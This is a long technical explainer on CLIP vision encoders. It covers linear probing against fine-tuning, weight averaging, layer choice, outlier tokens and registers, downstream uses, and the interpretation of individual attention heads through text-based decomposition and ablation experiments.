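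$$p(c\mid h)=\frac{\exp(w_c\cdot h+b_c)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k\cdot h+b_k)}$$

Training looks for the weights *w* and constants *b* that minimise

$$-\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid h_i)+\lambda\sum_c \lVert w_c\rVert^2$$

where *y<sub>i</sub>* is the correct label of image *i*. The term with λ penalises large weights, so that the classifier is less likely to fit accidents of a small training set. Zero-shot classification has nearly the same formula, but its weights come from the text encoder and it has no constants.

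For their vision transformers, Radford and colleagues fitted linear probes to the class token before projection. They used validation images to choose the regularization strength λ from values between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁶, then added those images back to the training set and measured accuracy on a separate test set. They repeated this for 66 models on 27 datasets. They preferred probes to fine-tuning, which trains the encoder further on each dataset, because fine-tuning can correct poor features and so hide the encoder's failures.

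The best CLIP model scored 5 points higher on average than the best earlier system. It beat the strongest ImageNet-trained network on 21 of the 27 datasets, leading by 14.7 points on German traffic signs. ImageNet has a single label for all traffic and street signs, and Radford and colleagues suggest that training on such labels may teach a network to ignore the differences between signs.

These probes mostly beat zero-shot classification by 10 to 25 points. Probe and zero-shot accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 across datasets, but they were within three points of each other on only five datasets, where both exceeded 90%. Prompts seem to work best where the features already separate the categories well. The prompts may not account for the whole gap, though, because the probes used the features before projection and zero-shot classification used the image vector after it.

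A successful probe shows that a linear classifier can find a property in the features, but not that CLIP uses the property to match images with captions. If a probe fails, the encoder may still represent the property in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

### Why people keep the encoder frozen

A frozen encoder, which accounts for most of the computation, has to run only once per image. The user can then train any number of probes on the saved vectors. A million image vectors from ViT-L/14 take up about 1.5 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Few labels may be enough, because a probe on the class token has only 1,025 numbers to learn per category, while the encoder has about 300 million weights.

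Fine-tuning usually gives higher accuracy on images like those in the new training set, but it can make the model worse on other kinds of images. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning with linear probing on ten datasets, starting from CLIP or from an encoder trained on images alone. Fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on familiar kinds of images, compared with 83% for linear probing, but 59% on shifted ones, such as sketches instead of photographs, where linear probing averaged 66%.

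They attribute this to what they call feature distortion, which a toy network can illustrate. The input is two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂. The encoder computes one feature, *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂, and the classifier multiplies it by *v*. The correct answer is 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, and pretraining has already found good encoder weights, *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 1. In every training example, *x*₂ is zero.

A linear probe keeps the encoder fixed and learns *v* = 2, which is correct for every input. Fine-tuning from *v* = 0 changes both *v* and *b*₁ until their product is 2. With very small steps, it stops at *v* ≈ 1.25 and *b*₁ ≈ 1.60. The training data doesn't affect *b*₂, which stays at 1, so the network multiplies *x*₂ by 1.25 instead of 2. It fits the training data exactly but makes large errors on inputs that vary in *x*₂.

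Kumar and colleagues prove a more general version for two-layer linear networks. They propose training a probe first and then fine-tuning from there. In the example, *v* would already be 2, so fine-tuning would have nothing to correct. In their experiments with real networks, this method changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did and was 10 points more accurate on shifted images. Ordinary fine-tuning beat linear probing on shifted images when the pretrained features were weak or the shift was small.

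Freezing the encoder doesn't remove the problem entirely. Radford and colleagues fitted a probe to ImageNet, which raised accuracy there from 76.2% to 85.4% but slightly lowered average accuracy on seven shifted datasets. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, and rose noticeably only on a dataset whose makers closely followed ImageNet's procedure. The encoder didn't change, so feature distortion can't explain these drops. The probe's weights must have fit regularities of ImageNet that did not hold elsewhere.

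Another remedy is to average the weights of the original and the fine-tuned model. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, combine the original weights θ₀ with the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

"Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models" recommends averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights equally (α = 0.5) when the user has no better information. This raised accuracy over earlier methods by 4 to 6 points on five shifted versions of ImageNet and by 1.6 points on ImageNet itself, and the resulting model takes no more compute to run. The result is surprising because averaging all the layers of two networks typically produces one that is no better than random. It seems to work here because the two models share part of their training.

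The loss of robustness varies between experiments. In *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023), fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet lowered average accuracy on five shifted datasets from 48.7% to 44.2%. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), the same kind of model dropped only from 57.4% to 56.6%, and weight averaging brought it to 58.1%. However, accuracy on ImageNet was 70.2% with averaging and 74.9% without. The different starting figures suggest that the two papers did not average over the same tests. Training settings may matter too. Wortsman and colleagues found that small changes in them could alter robustness substantially, and that accuracy on the target dataset alone was not enough to identify the best settings.

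Weight averaging also depends on the original model being good at the task. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that averaging helped on a collection of photographs and sketches, where zero-shot CLIP was already strong, but not on pictures from wildlife cameras, where CLIP was weak. *TRACER* (2026) reviews alternatives, including penalising changes to the weights and training the new model to match the old one's predictions. Even averaging changes many of the encoder's features. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning preserved 19% of the features that a sparse autoencoder found in the original model, while averaging preserved 43%.

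### Which layer to use

The best features often come from a layer before the last. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya and colleagues tested the frozen features of different layers of their largest model, which has 50. The best layer was around the 40th for detecting objects and estimating depth, and around the 30th for tracking an object through a video. Performance on most tasks declined quickly towards the end of the network.

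They found a similar pattern when they attached a language model to one of three layers and trained the encoder further:

| Layer attached to the language model | Questions about documents and charts | Captioning | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 65.5 | 112.8 | 76.9 |
| 47 | 65.9 | 115.7 | 78.1 |
| 50 (last) | 56.6 | 116.7 | 75.9 |

The captioning scores are on a scale that can exceed 100. Captioning was the only kind of task in the table for which the last layer was best. It is also the closest to the encoder's training task, which was matching whole images with descriptions.

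Bolya and colleagues conclude that the final layers act as a decoder that turns general features into the single vector the contrastive loss requires. In their ViT-L/14-sized model, this takes about six layers. Their improvements to CLIP's training recipe raised the best layer's object-detection score by almost 10 points, but the last layer's score soon stopped improving, so testing only that layer would have missed most of the gain. A larger batch and a higher learning rate, which help the network fit the contrastive loss, did not improve the detection features.

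OpenAI's design gives a simpler reason to avoid the last layer's patch tokens. CLIP computes the image vector from the class token alone, so the last layer's changes to the patch tokens never affect the loss. The patch tokens one layer earlier do affect it, because the class token attends to them in the last layer. This argument doesn't apply to Perception Encoder, which pools all the tokens at the end.

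The best layer differs between models and tasks, and finding it requires labelled examples. Some systems use several layers at once. *PixIE* (2026), a method for brightening dark photographs, uses patch tokens from four layers of a frozen encoder. Bolya and colleagues instead trained their encoder further to bring the useful features to its last layer. One version, for language models, drops the final three layers. Another, for spatial tasks, learns to reproduce its own layer-41 features along with the object outlines predicted by SAM 2.1, a model that separates objects from their surroundings.

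### Patch tokens with abnormally large norms

Tracking worked best with features from layer 32 of Perception Encoder. Bolya and colleagues found that from layer 33 on, every token attends to a few patch tokens in the background of the image, which probably explains why later layers do worse. Tracking compares patches directly, so it gets worse when some patch tokens no longer represent their own part of the image.

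*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) described patch tokens with unusually large norms, or vector lengths, in several vision transformers, including OpenCLIP. It examined them most closely in DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on images without captions. About 2% of DINOv2's patch tokens had norms roughly ten times those of the others. These tokens usually belonged to patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as parts of a plain wall.

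To find out what the large-norm tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens. The models predicted a patch's position in the image with 41.7% accuracy from an ordinary patch token and 22.8% from a large-norm token. Large-norm tokens did better on properties of the whole image. In classifying aircraft types, accuracy was 17.1% with one ordinary token, 79.1% with one large-norm token and 87.3% with the class token. Darcet and colleagues infer that the network detects redundant patches and reuses their tokens as scratch space for information about the whole image.

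"Vision Transformers Need Registers" proposed adding extra tokens, called register tokens, to the network's input. Like the class token, they have a learned starting value and belong to no patch. The network can use them as scratch space during its computation, and the user discards them at the end. In models trained with registers, the large norms disappeared from the patch tokens, and so did the bright spots in attention maps, which show which patches the class token attends to.

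Adding registers helped DINOv2 much more than CLIP. DINOv2's score for finding objects without labels rose from 35.3 to 55.4 on one dataset, while OpenCLIP's fell from 38.8 to 37.1. OpenCLIP became somewhat better at estimating depth, but its score for segmentation (assigning a category to every pixel) barely changed, from 26.6 to 26.7. Someone who displays CLIP's attention as an explanation has more reason to use registers than someone who only trains a classifier on its features.

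Estimates of how common outlier tokens are depend on how outliers are defined. Darcet and colleagues chose a cutoff after seeing a clear gap between two groups of norms. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the top 2% of each model's tokens as outliers. Using a percentage makes it easier to compare models with different typical norms, but it means every model has outliers, even one without a gap.

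Registers originally required training a model from scratch. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid et al., 2025) avoided this by tracing the large norms to their source. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the norms jumped after the MLP of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active on the affected tokens. The researchers then searched that layer and the earlier ones for the neurons with the highest average activation on those tokens. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The large norm moved to the chosen patch. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect, so the selected neurons control where the large norms appear.

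They could also move the large norms out of the image and into an extra token that starts as a vector of zeros. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%, and the patch tokens no longer contained outliers. When they silenced the neurons without providing a substitute, accuracy dropped by about 20%, which suggests that the network depends on this scratch space. Because they knew the mechanism, they could remove the outliers from the patch tokens without retraining the model. The extra token barely improved OpenCLIP as a feature extractor, though, raising a segmentation probe's score from 40.2 to 40.3.

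### What each kind of system takes

Systems built on CLIP use different outputs, and some use only one of the two encoders:

| Use | Output taken from CLIP |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | Class token before projection, or the image vector |
| Vision-language model, such as LLaVA | Patch tokens, often from the second-to-last layer |
| Image generator, such as Stable Diffusion | States of all the text tokens |
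| Caption scoring (CLIPScore) | Similarity of the image vector and the text vector |
| Filtering of web data | Similarity of the image vector and the text vector |
| Aesthetic and safety classifiers | Image vector |

Vision-language models are language models that accept pictures. LLaVA, an influential open model from 2023, kept CLIP frozen and trained a small connector that turns each patch token into a vector the language model can process like a word. LLaVA-1.5 takes the 576 patch tokens from the second-to-last layer of ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels and discards the class token.

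Image generators mostly use CLIP's text encoder. The first version of Stable Diffusion, from 2022, takes the final state of every text token, and the network that produces the picture attends to these states at each step. Tokens in the text encoder can't attend to later tokens, so in "a red cube" the state for "red" contains nothing about the cube, while the state for "cube" can contain both. Stable Diffusion XL uses the second-to-last layers of two CLIP text encoders. Later generators rely on CLIP less. FLUX.1 takes only one summary vector from it and gets the states of individual tokens from T5, a language model. Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, both from 2025, replace CLIP's text encoder with vision-language models. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 differed by generating pictures from CLIP image vectors, which another network predicted from the text.

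CLIPScore, from 2021, rates how well a caption fits a picture without needing a human-written caption for comparison:

$$\text{CLIPScore}=2.5\cdot\max(\cos(x,t),\,0)$$

The factor of 2.5 only rescales the similarity, so 0.27 becomes about 0.68. Filters for web data apply a cutoff to the same similarity. To build LAION-400M, LAION kept pairs whose similarity under OpenAI's ViT-B/32 was at least 0.3. Since the contrastive loss doesn't fix the absolute level of similarities, a cutoff chosen for one version of CLIP may be quite wrong for another.

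LAION's aesthetic predictor is a linear model that takes CLIP's image vector as input and is fitted to people's ratings of pictures. It helped select the training images for Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion's safety checker compares the CLIP image vector of each generated picture with stored vectors for 17 unwanted concepts, and blocks the picture if any similarity exceeds that concept's threshold. Mistakes in CLIP's features can affect the results of both systems.

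### Encoders in current vision-language models

OpenAI's CLIP has become less common in vision-language models, but most open ones still use its descendants. In early 2025, Bolya and colleagues compared their model with six others, all of which used contrastively pretrained encoders. Molmo used OpenAI's ViT-L/14, LLaVA-OneVision and Gemma 3 used SigLIP, Qwen2-VL used a CLIP model trained on more carefully filtered data, and two versions of InternVL used InternViT.

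Far fewer developers keep the encoder frozen. Google did so for Gemma 3, which let it use one encoder for language models of several sizes. The developers of Molmo, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL trained theirs further as part of the larger system. They had millions of training examples, so they had less to gain from freezing the encoder than someone with a few hundred labelled pictures.

Other reports from 2025 describe several approaches. Alibaba trained a new vision transformer from scratch for Qwen2.5-VL, beginning with a CLIP-style stage. For Qwen3-VL, it started from SigLIP 2 instead, continued training it, and also passed features from several intermediate layers to the language model. Moonshot AI started from SigLIP for Kimi-VL. GLM-4.1V-Thinking replaced contrastive features with those of AIMv2, an encoder that Apple trained to predict image patches and captions. Companies with closed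 models rarely describe their vision encoders, so these trends may not hold for them.

### Features learned from images alone

Meta's DINO models, which learn without captions, are the main alternative to CLIP as a source of frozen features. *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025) describes DINO's training method as self-distillation. Two copies of the network receive different crops of the same image, and one learns to reproduce the other's output. A DINO model has no text encoder, so it can't classify images from prompts by itself and can be compared with CLIP only as a feature extractor.

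DINO models are strong on tasks that depend on individual patches. *Another BRIXEL in the Wall* (2025) reports segmentation scores for the base-size models of DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. On varied everyday scenes, DINOv3 scored 46.7 and SigLIP 2 scored 36.6. On street scenes, they scored 61.1 and 44.2, respectively.

*DINOv3* (2025) compares its patch features with those of SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, always using the last layer. This fairly tests what users get by default, but it understates what Perception Encoder has learned from contrastive training, because its best spatial features lie about ten layers earlier.

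CLIP's descendants do better when a language model has to answer questions about the picture. Bolya and colleagues attached several frozen encoders to Llama 3.1 8B, using the best layer of each:

| Encoder | Parameters | Documents and charts | General questions | Locating described objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 0.3 billion | 53.5 | 72.7 | 65.0 |
| SigLIP 2, 384 pixels | 0.4 billion | 58.9 | 76.8 | 67.4 |
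| DINOv2-g, 448 pixels | 1.1 billion | 30.0 | 61.0 | 64.9 |

DINOv2 has more parameters and a higher resolution than the other models, but it scores far lower on documents. Its weakness at reading text also explains most of its deficit on general questions. The general-questions column averages four tests. On the one about text in photographs, DINOv2 scored 19.3 and CLIP scored 60.7. On the other three they were within four points of each other, and DINOv2 was slightly ahead at judging whether an object was present. Web captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, so CLIP's training rewards reading in a way that DINO's does not.

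DINO features may also be a better choice when image quality is poor. *PixIE* uses DINOv3 because it gave better restored photographs than the other encoders tested. DINOv3's deepest features also changed least between a clean image and a dark, degraded version, but this is weaker evidence because cosine similarities aren't directly comparable across feature spaces.

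## Splitting the image vector into layers, heads and patches

In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) traced similarity scores back into the image encoder. They split the image vector into a sum of contributions, one for each attention head and patch pair, and compared these contributions with text. They used OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B, mainly ViT-L/14.

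### Deriving the sum

The final class token of ViT-L/14 is the sum of its starting value *z*⁰ and the outputs *A<sup>l</sup>* and *M<sup>l</sup>* of the attention part and the MLP in each layer *l*:

$$z^{24}=z^{0}+\sum_{l=1}^{24}A^{l}+\sum_{l=1}^{24}M^{l}$$

The encoder then multiplies the class token by the projection matrix *P*. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and adding up the products. If we leave out normalisation for the moment, the image vector is therefore

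$$x=Pz^{0}+\sum_{l}PA^{l}+\sum_{l}PM^{l}$$

Each term on the right is a vector of 768 numbers in the joint space, so we can compare it with a text vector *t* just as we would the whole image vector *x*. The terms' dot products with *t* add up to *x*·*t*.

The attention terms split further, because each head's output is a weighted average of the values of all 257 tokens. A value is a linear function of its token, and a second linear map turns the head's output back into 1,024 numbers. If *W<sup>l,h</sup>* combines these two maps, the contribution of token *i* through head *h* of layer *l* is

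$$c_{i,l,h}=a_i^{l,h}\,P\,W^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$$

where *a* is the attention weight from the class token to token *i*. ViT-L/14 has 24 × 16 × 257 = 98,688 such contributions. Adding them up over all tokens for one head gives that head's contribution. Adding them up over all heads and layers for one position gives that patch's contribution.

Take an invented picture with a tiger in one patch and jungle in another. Suppose that two heads contribute to its similarity with the prompt "tiger", and that we have already divided by the lengths of the image and text vectors:

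| | Animal head | Location head | Sum for the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with the tiger | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Patch with the jungle | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Sum for the head | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

If all the other terms add another 0.10, the cosine similarity is 0.27, and 0.07 of it comes from the location head.

Layer normalisation complicates this, because the network normalises the class token before projecting it:

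$$\text{LN}(z)=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the class token's 1,024 entries, so they depend on all the terms. Gandelsman and colleagues record both while the encoder processes an image, then treat them as constants. They multiply every term by γ/σ and divide the remainder, β − γμ/σ, equally among the attention contributions. The sum is then exact for that image, but it predicts the effect of removing a head slightly less accurately, because removing the head would also change μ and σ. The normalisation at the start of each layer needs no correction, because the sum uses only the layers' outputs.

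### Which layers matter directly

A component's direct effect is its contribution to this sum. It excludes the component's indirect effects, which arise when later layers use its output to compute their own.

Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation to find which direct effects matter. They replaced a component's contribution to each image's vector with its average over ImageNet's validation images and measured how much zero-shot accuracy fell. The average is a better substitute than zero because it keeps the part of the contribution that is the same for every image and removes only the part that varies.

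Doing this to all 24 MLPs of ViT-L/14 at once lowered accuracy from 75.25% to 74.12%. The smaller ViT-B/16 dropped from 70.22% to 67.04%, and the larger ViT-H/14 from 77.95% to 76.30%. Most attention layers also had little direct effect. Accuracy hardly changed when averages replaced all but the last four attention layers, but fell drastically when they replaced those four as well. In ViT-L/14, most of the image vector's useful content therefore comes through the 64 heads in those four layers.

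The MLPs and early layers still matter, because the last four attention layers can only pass on what earlier layers put in the patch tokens. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, for example, silencing the few MLP neurons behind the outlier tokens did far more damage than replacing the direct effects of all the MLPs with their averages, which lost 3 points. Later work on neurons measures some of these indirect effects.

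### Describing a head with TextSpan

A head's contributions lie in the joint space, so text can describe them. Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm, TextSpan, that looks for the sentences that best capture how a head's contribution varies between images. For a set of sentences *T* and contributions *c*₁ to *c<sub>K</sub>* from *K* images, with average *c̄*, it tries to maximise the explained variance:

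$$V(T)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\lVert \text{Proj}_T(c_k-\bar c)\right\rVert^2$$

Proj<sub>*T*</sub> keeps only the part of a vector that some weighted sum of the sentences' text vectors can reproduce. Checking every possible set of sentences would take far too long, so the algorithm picks them one at a time:

1. Run the images through the encoder and record the head's contribution to each.
2. Encode 3,498 candidate sentences with CLIP's text encoder, and keep the part of each text vector that lies in the space of the head's outputs.
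3. Take the dot product of every sentence with every contribution, and choose the sentence whose dot products vary most across the images.
4. Subtract the chosen direction from all the contributions and all the candidates.
5. Return to step 3 until there are enough sentences.

TextSpan chooses sentences by variance because a sentence that fits every image equally well doesn't describe what the head distinguishes. If a head's dot products with "Image with a red color" are 0.06, 0.01 and 0.05 for three pictures, and its dot products with "A photo" are 0.08 for all three, TextSpan chooses the first sentence over the second, even though the second has higher values. The subtraction in step 4 prevents it from choosing several sentences that mean nearly the same thing.

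Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the contribution of each of ViT-L/14's 64 late heads with its projection onto that head's 60 sentences, and replaced everything else with its average. The model kept an accuracy of 72.77%.

This is less of a compression than it seems, because although the joint space has 768 dimensions, a head in ViT-L/14 works with values of length 64, so its contributions vary in only about 64 directions. Almost any 60 directions would cover most of them. Better evidence for the sentences is that they gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every set size from 10 to 60.

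### What the heads respond to

For some heads, the top sentences have an obvious theme. These examples are from ViT-L/14, whose layers the researchers number from 0 to 23:

| Head | Theme | Some of its top five sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people", "The number fifteen" |
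| Layer 21, head 11 | Location | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" |
| Layer 22, head 8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |
| Layer 21, head 3 | Unclear | "Precise timekeeping mechanism", "An image of Andorra", "thrilling sports challenge" |

The themes are people's summaries and can hide differences. For example, the sentences for the counting head mention both groups of objects and written numbers, which are quite different things to detect in a picture. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) notes that other researchers have since reported letter-reading heads in late layers too.

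The list of candidate sentences also affects the result. ChatGPT wrote the sentences, and after seeing the first results, Gandelsman and colleagues asked it for more about patterns they had found, such as colours and letters. A head may look more specialised if the list has many sentences about one theme and few about anything else the head responds to.

As a check, they searched ImageNet for the pictures whose contribution from a head best matched that head's top sentences, and the pictures mostly fitted the descriptions. They could also search without text by comparing two images' contributions from the same head. For one picture, the nearest neighbours under a colour head showed black-and-white objects, while those under a counting head showed two objects.

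### Removing the background from a decision

A stronger way to test a head's label is to remove the head and check for the effect the label implies. Gandelsman and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds cut out of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. The background is a spurious cue, since a duck in a forest is still a waterbird. Models often misclassify birds on mismatched backgrounds, so researchers report accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background.

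An invented picture of a landbird on water shows how the background can decide the result. The numbers are contributions to the cosine similarity with two prompts:

| | Prompt "waterbird" | Prompt "landbird" |
|---|---|---|
| Shape head | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| Location head | 0.030 | 0.012 |
| Everything else | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Total | 0.240 | 0.234 |
| Total with the location head at its average | 0.231 | 0.243 |

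The shape head favours the correct answer, "landbird", by 0.012, but the location head favours "waterbird" by 0.018. At CLIP's usual scale of 100, "waterbird" wins with a probability of 65%. Suppose the location head contributes 0.021 to each prompt on average. If we replace its actual contribution with that average, "landbird" wins with a probability of 77%.

In the real experiment, Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan sentences, marked the heads that seemed to concern location, and mean-ablated all of them. They did not choose heads by their effect on Waterbirds. As a control they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times, and reported the best of the five results:

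| Model | Worst group, unchanged | Location heads ablated | Best of five random ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | 72.9% | 57.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

The gain of 25 points for ViT-L/14 is large, but a lucky random choice achieved 10 points of it. The control matters just as much for ViT-B/16, where random heads gave more than half of the improvement. For ViT-H/14 the gain was only 6 points, and the results for the separate groups suggest why:

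| | ViT-L/14 before | ViT-L/14 after | ViT-H/14 before | ViT-H/14 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 93.1% | 92.1% | 69.8% | 62.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 66.2% | 77.8% | 37.2% | 43.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.7% | 72.9% | 71.0% | 87.9% |
| Landbirds on land | 94.8% | 94.9% | 96.4% | 98.0% |

ViT-H/14 misclassified 30% of waterbirds as landbirds even on water, where the background should have helped. It seems to have favoured the "landbird" prompt in general, which removing location heads can't correct. The ablation did narrow the difference between backgrounds for both kinds of bird, so the worst-group figure understates its effect on the background cue in this model.

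The method needs no training and no labelled bird images, but the user has to know in advance that the background is the problem and accept losing location information where it would have been useful.

### Which patches contribute

Adding up the contributions at each patch position produces a heatmap. For a prompt such as "An image of a dog", each patch's value is the dot product of its total contribution and the prompt's text vector. Gandelsman and colleagues subtract the average heatmap over all ImageNet categories, so that patches which raise every category's score don't stand out. They then apply a threshold to the heatmap to get an outline of the object.

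They tested the outlines on 4,276 ImageNet pictures in which people had marked the object. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. The patch contributions scored a mean of 54.5%, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier method in the comparison and 43.8% for the raw attention weights. Attention weights show how much the class token takes from each patch, while the contributions also show whether that information resembles the prompt.

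If we also keep heads and patches separate, we can see which patches contribute to one sentence through one head. In a picture of the Eiffel Tower, the highest-scoring sentence for a location head in layer 22 was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the contribution came from the patches that show the tower. The class token's attention to itself matters little, since averaging it out lowered the accuracy of ViT-L/14 by less than a percentage point.

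A bright patch in such a heatmap may reflect evidence from elsewhere in the image, because the contributions come from patch tokens as they enter a late layer, and by then twenty or so layers of attention have mixed information between them. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) also distinguishes a token at a component's input from a square of the original image. The outlier tokens described earlier are an extreme case, since they sit on plain background but hold information about the whole image.

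### Other vision transformers

Image models such as DINO have no text encoder, so we can't directly use text to describe their heads. Balasubramanian and colleagues solved this in two steps. First, they wrote a program that works backwards from a model's output through the recorded computation. It splits the output into terms wherever the computation is linear, and stops where it isn't. Researchers therefore don't have to derive a new formula for every architecture, including ones like Swin and MaxViT, which restrict attention to parts of the image.

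Second, they trained a linear map *f<sub>i</sub>* for each component *i*, so that the mapped contributions add up to something close to CLIP's image vector for the same picture. The training loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\left[1-\cos\left(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\,x_{\text{CLIP}}\right)\right]+\lambda\sum_i\lVert f_i^{\top}f_i-I\rVert$$

The second term keeps each map close to a rotation, which preserves lengths. Without it, training could enlarge a feature that was minor in the original component, so the text would describe the map more than the model.

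They checked this on DeiT, a transformer trained to classify ImageNet. DeiT's own classifier has a vector for each category, so they could describe every component without CLIP. On average, 18.5% of a component's top ten categories were the same after mapping, compared with 8% when a single unrestricted map was used for all components. The test is strict, because it counts a near miss such as "filing cabinet" for "medicine cabinet" as a mismatch, but the low overlap still suggests treating individual labels with caution.

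The last few layers are not equally important in all vision transformers. When Balasubramanian and colleagues ablated the last layers of CLIP or DINOv2, accuracy on ImageNet quickly fell to zero. For the four models trained on ImageNet, it fell gradually and reached zero only after they had ablated more than half the layers.

They often found no one-to-one match between components and features. Several heads could encode colour, and one head could encode both colour and texture, so they scored every pair of component and feature instead of assigning each head a role. To score a head for "pattern", they took the space spanned by phrases such as "spotted pattern" and "striped pattern", and measured how closely the head's contribution followed the whole image vector within that space.

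For Waterbirds, they ablated the ten components most related to location and least related to birds. Worst-group accuracy rose in all six models. For example, it rose from 50.7% to 74.4% for CLIP ViT-B/16 and from 80.0% to 91.1% for DINO. They had rebuilt the dataset to exclude backgrounds that already contained birds, so the CLIP figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) extends the idea to models that generate text. It uses a search related to TextSpan to find heads for colours, numbers or sentiment, then strengthens or weakens them to change the model's output. All these methods measure only direct effects.

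### How consistent the roles are

Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledged that many heads had no clear role. They offered three explanations: a head may have no coherent role, the list of sentences may lack the right description for it, or it may have a role only in combination with other heads.

Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, tried to measure how common clear roles are. They ran TextSpan on the last four layers of six CLIP models and had ChatGPT name the theme of each head's five top sentences. They then counted the heads for which at least three sentences fitted the theme, judging the fit by hand. A follow-up by Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, replaced the human judge with three language models and accepted a sentence only if all three agreed. The table gives the results for five of the models,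 with the follow-up's figures for three, four and five sentences added together in the middle column:

| Model and training data | At least 3 of 5 fit (2024, by hand) | At least 3 of 5 fit (2025, language models) | All 5 fit (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 44% | 75% | 17% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 35% | 79% | 21% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 45% | 66% | 25% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 17% | 77% | 27% |
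| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 56% | 84% | 33% |

Both papers conclude that larger models have more interpretable heads. The last column supports this, but the middle one doesn't for OpenAI's models. The two counts also differ widely for the same criterion, by 60 points for one model. Evidently, how interpretable a head seems depends a lot on who names the themes and who judges the sentences. Even by the highest full-agreement figure, two-thirds of the heads in the last four layers have at least one top sentence that doesn't fit.

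The 2024 paper also measured how often heads share a theme. Overlap scores were lower for ViT-L/14 (0.34 to 0.36) than for the smaller models (0.44 to 0.54). Because heads share themes, removing one head for a given property often leaves others that encode it.

The follow-up gives better evidence that the consistent heads matter. Madasu and colleagues set the attention weights of these heads to zero, which removes both their direct and indirect effects. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in a hundred categories, fell from 68.2% to 51.7%. Removing the same number of other heads at random lowered accuracy much less. In ViT-L/14, removing the consistent heads lowered accuracy by under 3 points, perhaps because a larger model has more heads that can compensate for the missing ones. Removing the location heads of ViT-B/16 lowered its accuracy at recognising the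 country in a photograph from 22.8% to 14.1%, while removing heads for unrelated concepts had little effect.

There may be too few heads for each to have a single role. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) argues this for the ResNet versions of CLIP and splits the image vector into neuron-head pairs. Whole heads are still a convenient unit, and *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) uses them to search for the sources of social bias.

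### Reading concepts from the weights

TextSpan's description of a head depends on the images that the researcher runs through it. If the collection contains no snow, TextSpan can't find that a head responds to winter. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, avoid this with a method called SITH, which analyses the matrix *W* of each head instead of its outputs. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts, so that for an incoming token *z* the head produces

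$$\sum_{j=1}^{64}\sigma_j\,(u_j\cdot z)\,v_j$$

Each part measures how far the token points in an input direction *u<sub>j</sub>*, multiplies the result by a strength σ<sub>*j*</sub>, and adds that much of an output direction *v<sub>j</sub>* to the class token. Each head in ViT-L/14 has 64 parts, so the last four layers have 4,096 in total.

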